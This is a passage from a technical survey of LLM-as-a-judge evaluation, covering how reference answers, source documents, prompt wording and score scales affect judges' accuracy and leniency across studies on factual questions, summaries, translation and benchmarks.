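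Badshah and colleagues tested the method with small judges: Qwen3 models from 4B to 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. With a 20% limit on errors, Qwen3 14B could grade only about 45% of TriviaQA answers from memory, even though TriviaQA is old and fairly easy. With search, it could grade more of the rest. A larger judge would presumably need to search less often.

Search results are weaker than a checked reference because the judge still has to find the answer in them and decide which source to believe. The method also still needs references. It uses a sample with known labels to set its thresholds, and Badshah and colleagues obtained those labels by comparing each answer with a reference. In one version of the experiment, a reference-guided LLM judge made the comparison.

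## Reference answers for open-ended tasks

Most requests to a chatbot have many good answers, and a reference is only one of them. One instruction in AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, is to find the correct word group for "Happy, Joyful". One candidate answered "Happy -> Emotions" and the other "Emotions", and people preferred the second. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write a reference, which classed the two words as synonyms. That is also a fair answer, but GPT-4 as judge then criticized both candidates for not mentioning synonyms, and chose the first. It had also chosen the first without a reference, so the reference didn't cause the mistake, but it gave the judge an irrelevant reason to mark both answers down.

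On an open-ended task, the judge has to work out whether a difference from the reference is an error or just another choice. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four kinds of text with and without a human-written reference. They compared its grades with human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives tau multiplied by 100. Higher numbers in the similarity column mean that the references more closely resembled the answers.

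| Task | Similarity | No reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 34.6 | 41.5 |
| Turning data into sentences | 59 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| Summaries | 24 | 31.8 | 32.6 |
| Story endings | 13 | 23.8 | 17.6 |

References helped most in translation and did substantial harm on story endings, where they had little in common with the answers. Similarity doesn't fully explain this, because the references for data were close to the answers and still didn't help.

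### Telling the judge how to use the reference

A judge may use a reference better if the prompt explains what the reference is for. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven open-weight judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared 1,385 pairs of answers, in both orders, from five datasets labeled with human preferences. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human preference, so guessing would score 50%.

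| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% |
| Reference included, with little guidance | 74.0% |
| "Which answer is more similar to the reference?" | 77.7% |
| Reference included, with instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The best prompt, which Shi and colleagues call RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check each candidate's facts against the reference, work out how the reference satisfies the request, and compare how closely the candidates match it. It also discourages content that goes beyond the reference.

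Without such guidance, a better reference made little difference. The prompt that scored 74.0% with GPT-4o's references scored 73.3% when each judge wrote its own.

The gain from RefEval also depends on which reference-free prompt we compare it with. On MT-Bench, probably the most varied of the five datasets, RefEval scored 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for a reference-free prompt from an earlier study and 70.9% for the one Shi and colleagues designed. On the other four datasets, RefEval beat every reference-free prompt by about three points or more.

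### Weak judges gain most

The average hides large differences between judges. The table shows seven of the eleven.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
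| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |

Judges that did badly without a reference mostly gained a lot from having one, while the best judges gained little or lost slightly. The paper's text describes a significant improvement for every judge, but the last two rows contradict this.

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the paper's results don't fully agree. The eleven judges' individual figures average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with RefEval, a gain of 4.2 points, while the overall averages give a gain of 5.4. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 0.3 points in the table, but it rose from 83.2% to 85.6% with the same references in a separate test on four of the five datasets. It seems safer to conclude that strong judges gain a little than that they gain nothing.

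This pattern fits the results of Krumdick and colleagues on questions with one correct answer, where references helped most when the judge could not answer correctly itself. GPT-4o has more knowledge than a 7B model, and its references supply some of it. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its score rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. With the prompt that asks only about similarity to the reference, its score fell to 84.6%. A strong judge apparently does worse when it has to match texts instead of assessing them.

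GPT-4o without a reference was also more accurate than the average small judge with one. Anyone who can afford to use a strong model for all the judging will probably get better verdicts that way. But a strong model needs to write each reference only once, and a cheap judge can then use it for any number of candidates.

The references don't have to come from a frontier model. In the four-dataset test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.0% with references by Mistral Nemo 12B, a much weaker model. With references by Tulu 2 7B, it scored 83.4%, about the same as without references.

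References also increased agreement between two judges, from 76.6% of pairs without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the common ground a reference gives the judges, but higher accuracy could also explain it. Two judges that are each right 73.7% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 61.2% of pairs, and at 79.1% accuracy they would agree on 66.9%. This 5.7-point rise is slightly larger than the 4.8 points observed.

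### Several references, stronger judges and single scores

Using several references, which can show the judge more than one good answer, improved accuracy only slightly in one study. Shi and colleagues collected references from five frontier models, had the judge compare the candidates once with each reference, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using five references required five times as many judgments as using one.

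Putting three references into one prompt gave lower accuracy than using one. On four of the datasets, the similarity prompt with a single reference was 77.0% accurate. With three references, accuracy was 76.2% when the prompt asked which candidate was closer to them overall, and 74.8% when it asked which best matched any one of them. The five references may have been alike, since they all came from chatbots of the same period, and a set of deliberately different answers might help more.

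For stronger judges, the evidence is a small case study on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive. With RefEval, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6% after one of the researchers edited 23 of the machine-written references, seeing only the instructions and not the candidate answers. But all 23 came from pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so its accuracy on those pairs could hardly fall, and its overall gain amounts to about five pairs. The result shows that correcting a reference can correct the judge's verdict, but not how much a frontier judge gains from human references in general.

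Shi and colleagues also had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-scoring answer as the winner, which tests only whether the scores are in the right order. Adding a reference answer raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven open-weight judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Training a model with reference-guided verdicts

Small improvements in judging can matter more when a model learns from the verdicts. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 60,000 instructions for which DeepSeek-V3 had written references. The models first learned to imitate the references. Each model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself. Further training made its best answer more likely and its worst answer less likely. One version of each model judged with the reference and another without it.

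The table gives scores on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Plus own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Plus own verdicts, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

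Self-judging produced most of the improvement over imitation, and references added another 2 to 6 points. The smallest gain, Qwen's 2.3 points on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. The reference-guided models did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a reward model that needed preference data of its own.

The benefit was clear for both models on coding and maths, where answers are easier to check. On creative tasks it was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. No people graded the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect the scoring biases of LLM judges.

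### A reference answer or the source document

For summaries and for answers based on retrieved passages, the judge can also be given the source document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared this with providing a reference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people have labeled each sentence as accurate or not. The prompts differed only in whether they included the article, a human-written reference summary, both, or neither.

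| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Accurate sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article or the reference, the judge flagged nearly every sentence, and 54.4% of the flagged sentences contained errors. Giving it the article stopped most of the false alarms and raised this share to 73.9%. The reference alone did not stop most of them, and adding it to the article brought most of them back, lowering the share to 57.9%. Adding the reference thus removed 82% of the article's gain on this measure and 74% of its gain in balanced accuracy.

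A reference summary covers only part of the article. If an accurate sentence reports a fact that the reference leaves out, a judge comparing the two flags the sentence as unsupported. It is less clear why the judge did this even when it also had the article. The paper suggests that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article for the right passage. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

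Two repetitions gave almost the same figures, but they used the same summaries and judge. The judge also ran three times per summary, and a sentence counted as flagged if any run flagged it, which increases false alarms in every condition.

The paper's three authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Those 32 included the two predictions about references on news summaries, but the authors made the first after seeing the results without a reference, and the second after seeing the results with the reference alone. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates.

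Some of the paper's other effects depend on how it scored the judge. The judge described errors in its own words, so the researchers had to decide whether each complaint referred to a labeled error. Their main method used a small language model to decide, and a stricter one checked for overlap with the text the judge had quoted. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved passages, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91% under the main method, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under the strict one. The news result depends less on the scoring method, since giving the judge only the reference was slightly worse than giving it nothing under both methods (0.562 against 0.574 under the strict one).

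A reference helped on single-answer questions. On HaluEval, it raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while a supporting passage alone raised it only to 0.852. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by 0.051. These results come from labels, so they don't depend on the scoring method, but the researchers ran this test after their planned experiments.

The gain may be overstated because it is measured from 0.645, the judge's score when given only the question and answer. The judge scored higher, at 0.790, when given the answer without the question. Including the question seems to have led the judge to settle on its own answer and reject any that differed. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts were also worded differently.

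### Why the two studies disagree

The studies conflict most directly on summaries. Shi and colleagues used five datasets, including InstruSum, where each item contains a source document and an instruction for summarizing it. Adding a reference raised accuracy on InstruSum from 71.0% to 74.5%, presumably with the source in the prompt both times. On FRANK, adding a reference alongside the source greatly harmed performance.

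The judge's task differed between the two experiments. On InstruSum, it chose the better of two summaries, so it could mark both down for mentioning a fact that the reference omits and still choose correctly. On FRANK, it decided whether each sentence was wrong, so marking down an accurate sentence was itself an error. The 1-to-5 scores don't resolve this, because Shi and colleagues used only their order.

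The human labels also measured different things. The people who compared InstruSum summaries considered how well each one followed the instruction, including what it covered, and a good reference provides evidence of that. The FRANK labels record only whether the article supports a sentence, and a reference can't show whether the article supports a fact that the reference omits.

Shi and colleagues' datasets were also less open-ended than the phrase "open-ended tasks" suggests. The researchers left out brainstorming and open questions from one dataset, partly because such tasks are subjective, and kept only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. LLMBar, which supplied two of the five datasets, focuses on objective differences in how well answers follow instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, references written by GPT-4 raised its accuracy as a judge from 72.6% to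 79.9% on LLMBar but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.7% on AlpacaFarm.

Better instructions might have reduced the harm on FRANK, but RefEval's probably wouldn't have. They discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and treating such content as suspect seems to have caused the false alarms. A prompt for checking facts would need the opposite instruction, that a fact missing from the reference is not an error. Neither study tested this, and until someone does, a judge that checks a summary's accuracy should get the source and no reference. A weak judge that chooses between two answers is likely to benefit from a good reference and instructions for using it.

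### References adapted to each answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the harmless differences between reference and answer. In their method, RevisEval, a language model revises the candidate answer to improve it on the criterion being graded, and the revised text becomes the reference. This reference keeps the candidate's approach and much of its wording, so the remaining differences should mostly come from faults the reviser corrected.

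For story endings, GPT-4's tau with human ratings (again multiplied by 100) was 25.1 using adapted references, 17.6 using human references and 23.8 using none. Adapted references therefore avoided the harm caused by human references but were only slightly better than no reference. Averaged over the four tasks in the first table, tau was 34.3 with adapted references and about 32 with either human references or none.

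In pairwise judging, the reviser picks one of the two candidates at random and revises it, using the other as guidance. GPT-4's average accuracy on three preference datasets was 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with a reference it had written directly and 78.1% with one adapted from a candidate. The method needs two model calls per judgment, but it beat a majority vote of three reference-free judgments on all three datasets, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

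For the "Happy, Joyful" question, the adapted reference was the single word "Emotions", and the judge now chose correctly. But that reference is identical to the second candidate, so the reviser had in effect already made the choice, and the judge only had to match the two. This works when the reviser is right, but any error it overlooks stays in the reference, and the faulty answer then matches it. The experiments also date from 2024 and used GPT-4 or a small Llama model, so they don't show whether a current judge would benefit.

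### Judging translations

Adapted references did not beat human ones in translation (40.7 against 41.5), where human references are already close to the candidates. A sentence can have many good translations, but they all have to express the same meaning, so a reference translation, unlike a reference summary, covers nearly everything a good candidate should contain.

The first results with LLM judges showed that a strong judge could work without a reference. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, had GPT-4 score individual translations with a prompt called GEMBA and averaged the scores for each translation system. GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as professional annotators when it had a human reference, and 87.6% when it did not. However, they tried four versions of the prompt, and the reference helped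 in two and hurt in two. Adding the reference raised agreement from 89.1% to 91.2% when the prompt used one to five stars, but lowered it from 91.2% to 89.1% when the prompt used five named quality classes. Averaged over all four versions, the reference raised agreement by less than half a percentage point.

Weaker judges benefited more from the reference. On individual English–German translations, a reference raised tau from 0.18 to 0.31 for Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and from 0.31 to 0.36 for GPT-4. On the other two language pairs, it also improved Davinci-003 but made GPT-4 slightly worse.

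Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, tested how the reference and the source sentence each affect an LLM judge. GPT-3.5 ranked 75.9% of system pairs correctly when it saw only the translation, 87.6% with the source added, 89.1% with the reference added and 87.6% with both. The source therefore didn't help GPT-3.5 when it already had a reference. Small Llama 2 and Mistral models also did best with a reference, and the source sometimes made them worse. *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?* (2024) tested eight language pairs and also found references important.

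This is the opposite of the result on news summaries, probably because a reference translation contains almost the same information as the source and is in the same language as the candidate. A judge with weak language skills can therefore compare the reference with the candidate more easily. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that showing Gemini 2.5 Flash the source reduced the share of errors it caught by 7 percentage points for English–German translations and 11 for English–Russian ones.

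A translation should still be judged against the meaning of the source text. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," where the proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a judge that relies on the reference may reject a more faithful translation that keeps the ambiguity.

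Gain and colleagues tested how much automatic metrics rely on the source and the reference by replacing one or the other with text from an unrelated example. For COMET, a model trained to score translations using both texts, the wrong reference lowered the score of a good translation more than ten times as much as the wrong source did. COMET is not an LLM judge, but the test would work equally well on one.

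Human translations are also no longer reliably better than the machine translations they help to grade. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the annual WMT translation campaigns, in which professional annotators mark errors in both the human reference and the systems' output. The reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. Depending on the campaign, 19% to 87% of the reference's segments contained a marked error. A judge that treats such a reference as the standard will sometimes penalize a translation where it improves on the reference.

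*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that reference-free translation metrics no longer lag far behind reference-based ones, and that current metrics typically use a reference when there is one and work without it otherwise. The organizers of WMT's 2025 translation task used a reference-free LLM judge, GEMBA-ESA.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, improved on that judge by changing other parts of the design. They had GPT-5.4 mark the errors in English–Russian translations and compared its marks with those of two professional linguists. GEMBA-ESA reached an F1 of 31.0, and a prompt with more detailed instructions and carefully checked examples reached 48.7. A third linguist scored 45.5 against the same two linguists. The study did not test adding a reference, but better instructions and examples improved these judges much more than a reference had improved GPT-4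 in 2023.

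## When judges misuse a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer can draw on both the reference and the facts it learned in training. These usually agree, but they conflict when the reference is wrong, when the facts have changed since the judge's training, or when a test deliberately departs from the real world. The judge may then grade by what it learned in training, even when instructed to use the reference. It may also follow the reference too literally and reject good answers that differ from it only in detail.

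### Swapping the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose. They took 1,000 short factual questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question in the same dataset, usually an answer of the same type, such as one person for another. In a plausible swap, it was a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to look like a natural mistake.

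Each question also had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. This gives four pairings, shown here for a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup.

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate's answer | Verdict the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Buffon (original) | Buffon | Correct |
| Gianluigi Buffon (original) | Jens Lehmann | Incorrect |
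| Jens Lehmann (swapped) | Lehmann | Correct |
| Jens Lehmann (swapped) | Buffon | Incorrect |

Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded the answers with a widely used OpenAI prompt for factual questions. A judge that followed the prompt would grade all four pairings correctly. With the swapped reference, a judge that relied only on its own correct knowledge would get both pairings wrong (0%), while a judge that rejected every answer would get one right (50%).

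The next table gives results for SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns cover only the swapped reference and show how often the judge accepted the answer that matched it and how often the judge rejected the answer that matched the original.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answer accepted | Original answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
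| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

With the swapped reference, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B rejected most of the true answers and most of the answers that matched the reference. They graded as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and their own knowledge, which almost no answer could do. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to replacing the reference with its own knowledge. It usually accepted the true answer and rejected about half of the answers that matched the reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen3 seemed to accept an answer that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge.

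Lee and colleagues say that judges generally disregard the reference. This is only partly true of GPT-4o, which disregarded the reference when it should have accepted an answer but usually applied it when it should have rejected one.

### What makes a judge overrule the reference

The swap itself might confuse a judge, regardless of the judge's own knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions first. When a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap between the original and swapped references almost vanished, so swapping a reference does little harm when the new one matches the judge's own answer.

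The control also shows that disagreement alone isn't enough to make a judge overrule a reference. In these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. A judge that always put its own answer first should have done clearly better with the swapped reference, but accuracy was about the same with both. Perhaps the judges were unsure of these answers, or the two answers were close in meaning, like "separationism" and "secularism" in one of the paper's examples.

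Other results also suggest that the strength of the judge's knowledge matters. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. On FreshQA, they lost more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

Random swaps can also produce absurd references. In one, the main enemy of Mowgli in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell, an American actor. Plausible swaps are closer to the errors in real answer keys, and they reduced the judges' accuracy less. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 22.0 points with plausible swaps and 48.7 points with random ones. On the other three datasets, eleven of the thirteen judges lost less than six points with plausible swaps. The random-swap figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often judges overrule ordinary references.

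Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its loss on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, but telling it to reason before grading raised the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had cited its own knowledge against the reference in all of them. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning before grading reduced the loss, from 22.0 points to 17.8 on SciQ and from 10.9 to 2.3 on PopQA.

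### Size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are no better at following a swapped reference. The results for Qwen models that don't reason before answering fit this conclusion. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points and Qwen3 4B lost 44.3.

Among the reasoning versions, however, the larger model did much better. The 30B version lost 13.8 points, while the 4B version lost 40.0. GPT-5, which also reasons, lost 2.3 points, and no more than 2.8 on any dataset. These small losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all judges showed substantial drops.

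Two Qwen pairs are too few to show how size and reasoning combine, and the models in each pair also differ in their training. It is also unclear why models trained to reason did better, even though asking GPT-4o to reason sometimes made it worse. Still, the results suggest that mainly older and smaller judges overrule the reference. The experiment included no model later than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

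### When overruling the reference is a mistake

A judge should follow the reference when the reference is newer than the judge's training data. If a country has elected a new president since the judge was trained, a judge that relies on its training data will mark up-to-date answers wrong.

A judge should also follow the reference when a test changes a familiar problem to see whether a model is reasoning or reciting. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) used altered versions of well-known elementary school problems, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without a firm instruction not to question the reference, the judge disputed the problem instead of grading the answer, showing the same weakness the test was designed to detect in the candidates. The final prompt guaranteed that the problem contained no typos and that the reference was absolutely correct.

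Some cases are harder to classify. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) manually checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed a narrower meaning, such as who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate replied that the boy and girl have no names, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted this. The verdict was wrong by the rules of the test, but many people would have understood the question as the candidate did.

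### Whether overruling can rescue a faulty answer key

Reference answers are wrong often enough to affect benchmark scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of very hard questions from many disciplines. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting the benchmark raised the measured accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

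In principle, a judge that recognizes a wrong reference can avoid marking down a correct answer. The swap experiment suggests that judges that do this usually also accept more wrong answers when the reference is right. With plausible wrong references on SciQ, GPT-4o still rejected the true answer 93.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 96.4% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected it only 40.8% of the time, but when the reference was right, it also rejected only 69.4% of the plausible wrong answers. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges also rejected many correct answers.

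A reference can also be incomplete or out of date even if it was correct when written. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in 400 answers from an older dataset whose labels depend on agreement with references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct are factually incorrect. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a judge given only the references wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted 5. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

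Their grader, FactForm, normally accepts an answer that matches the reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm consults a short note based on Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot bias it toward misleading evidence. FactForm's average error, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that saw only references. But on answers that the old labels marked correct, a plain yes/no judge with the references did better, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Consulting the note seems worthwhile mainly when the references have gaps.

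Another option is to use a judge to find bad keys before grading begins. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had OpenAI's o1 review 100 grade-school maths questions, together with the official answers and some models' responses. o1 flagged invalid questions with 98% precision. However, of the roughly 30 questions that people found invalid, nearly all were invalid because of faults in the automatic grading program. Only about one had an incorrect key, so the test gives little evidence of how well a judge can find wrong keys.

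When a judge overrides the reference answer without reporting it, a candidate's score depends on the judge's own knowledge. It seems better to have the judge grade by the reference answer and report any suspected error in it separately. A person can then check the reference answer and, if it is wrong, correct it and regrade every candidate against the new version.

### Matching the reference too strictly

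On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law*, the judge made the opposite mistake and rejected too many correct answers. The questions came from a South Korean government website where people ask about fire-safety rules, and the references were the National Fire Agency's official replies. The judge, GPT-4o, was grading its own answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so its leniency, the share of its errors that were wrong acceptances, was only about 8%. By its verdicts, 62.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 72.0% by the human ratings.

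One question was whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and that the person should consult the local fire station. The candidate listed all eight exemptions in the technical standard, including the relevant one. The human raters accepted this answer, but the judge did not. A strict human examiner might have agreed with the judge, since the reader still has to work out which exemption applies.

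The prompt probably contributed to the strictness. It required each answer to be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one, without defining this standard, and it allowed no explanation before the verdict. The human ratings were also open to dispute. Two of the paper's authors rated the answers using the official replies and the relevant rules, a task that did not require legal expertise. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

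*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) finds a similar problem in physics marking, where the clearest judge failure it tested was anchoring to the supplied reference material.

But judges with references can err in different directions on the same benchmark. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well chatbots remember their users, classified the errors of two judges, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1. Correct answers marked incomplete made up 25% of POLLUX's errors and 9% of DeepSeek-R1's. Wrong answers marked correct made up 3% of POLLUX's and 22% of DeepSeek-R1's.

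### Leniency when every judge has the answer

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured this variation on a larger scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten reasoning models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. All the designs had the verified answer when they graded the same 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to HLE questions. Mean accuracy was 96.5%, and individual designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

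The type of error varied much more than accuracy did. The table gives totals for each prompt over 12,000 verdicts. The last two columns follow from the published leniency figures and error counts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with four examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with detailed rules and 14 examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

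Wrong acceptances fell by a quarter and wrong rejections tripled when the long prompt replaced the minimal one, a change that accuracy alone would not show.

The long prompt also required the judge to verify the reasoning even when the final answer matched the reference, and to mark the whole response false if it found one critical error. A right answer with faulty reasoning could therefore pass under the minimal prompt and fail under the long one. This added rule may explain much of the strictness, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the prompt's length.

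The judge model mattered more than the prompt. Leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the least accurate judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored answers from another Gemini model, but the study could not test this because it had answers from only one model. Reducing reasoning effort from medium to low had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency.

Disagreement was concentrated in the 47 ambiguous items, which people had to label. Pairs of designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed on an average of 36.5% of these items, compared with 4.1% of all 600. Vaugrante and Hagendorff selected the ambiguous items for the disagreement they caused, which explains part of this difference.

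Labeling the other items by judge consensus also affects the comparison of prompts. On the ambiguous items, the long prompt was more accurate than the minimal one (66.3% against 61.8%), although the difference could be due to chance. The long prompt's lower overall accuracy comes entirely from the consensus-labeled items, where a judge that disagrees with the majority always counts as wrong, even if it has correctly identified an error.

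The experiment had no reference-free condition, so it can't show how much the verified reference improved the judges' accuracy or changed their leniency. It also can't show whether the judges were right to trust the reference, since the consensus labels would not reveal an error in it that nearly all of them followed.

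## How a judge turns its assessment into a number

A judge writes its score as text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a number. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After writing "Score:", for example, a judge might assign a probability of 0.55 to "4", 0.25 to "3", 0.15 to "5", and 0.05 to all other tokens combined.

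The software running the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest, so this answer would get a 4 every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer would get a 4 in 55% of runs and a 3 in 25%. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the odds. If z(s) is the raw value that the model computes for token s, the probability of that token is

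p(s) = exp(z(s) / T) / Σ exp(z(t) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens t. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favor the likeliest token. At 0.5, the 4 in this example would come up about 78% of the time. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

Both methods keep only one score, so a 4 with a probability of 0.55, when 3 has a probability of 0.25, looks the same as a 4 with a probability of 0.99.

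### Levels that judges rarely use

A judge can leave most of the levels in its prompt unused. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade news summaries from 1 to 100 and plotted 64,000 of the scores. Most fell between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby scores such as 92, and there were smaller peaks at other multiples of five.

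LLM judges favor round numbers and rarely give scores below 60, likely in part because models learn which numbers people write. People also favor round numbers, and school grades below 60 are uncommon. Stureborg and colleagues mention both parallels but do not settle how models acquire these habits.

Newer judges show similar patterns. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the numbers at the ends of the scale. GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 of its own answers to maths, science, coding and general requests. The last column of the table rescales each score so that the bottom of its scale is 0 and the top is 100.

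| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of answers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

Many of the answers were correct and deserved full marks, so the first row is not a fault in itself. But on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge usually gave the whole number 7 instead of the maximum, 7.2. As a result, 81.5% of the answers ended up more than 10 positions away from where the same judge had put them on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused much less trouble, because the whole number 2 is almost at the top.

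These scales are not ones anybody would use in practice, but they show that the judge's scores depend partly on which numbers are familiar to it. Switching between ordinary scales also changes the results, though less. Changing from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 4.8% of the answers on a maths benchmark by more than 10 positions, and 20.0% on an instruction-following benchmark. Some of this movement would occur even if the judge graded the same answers twice on the same scale.

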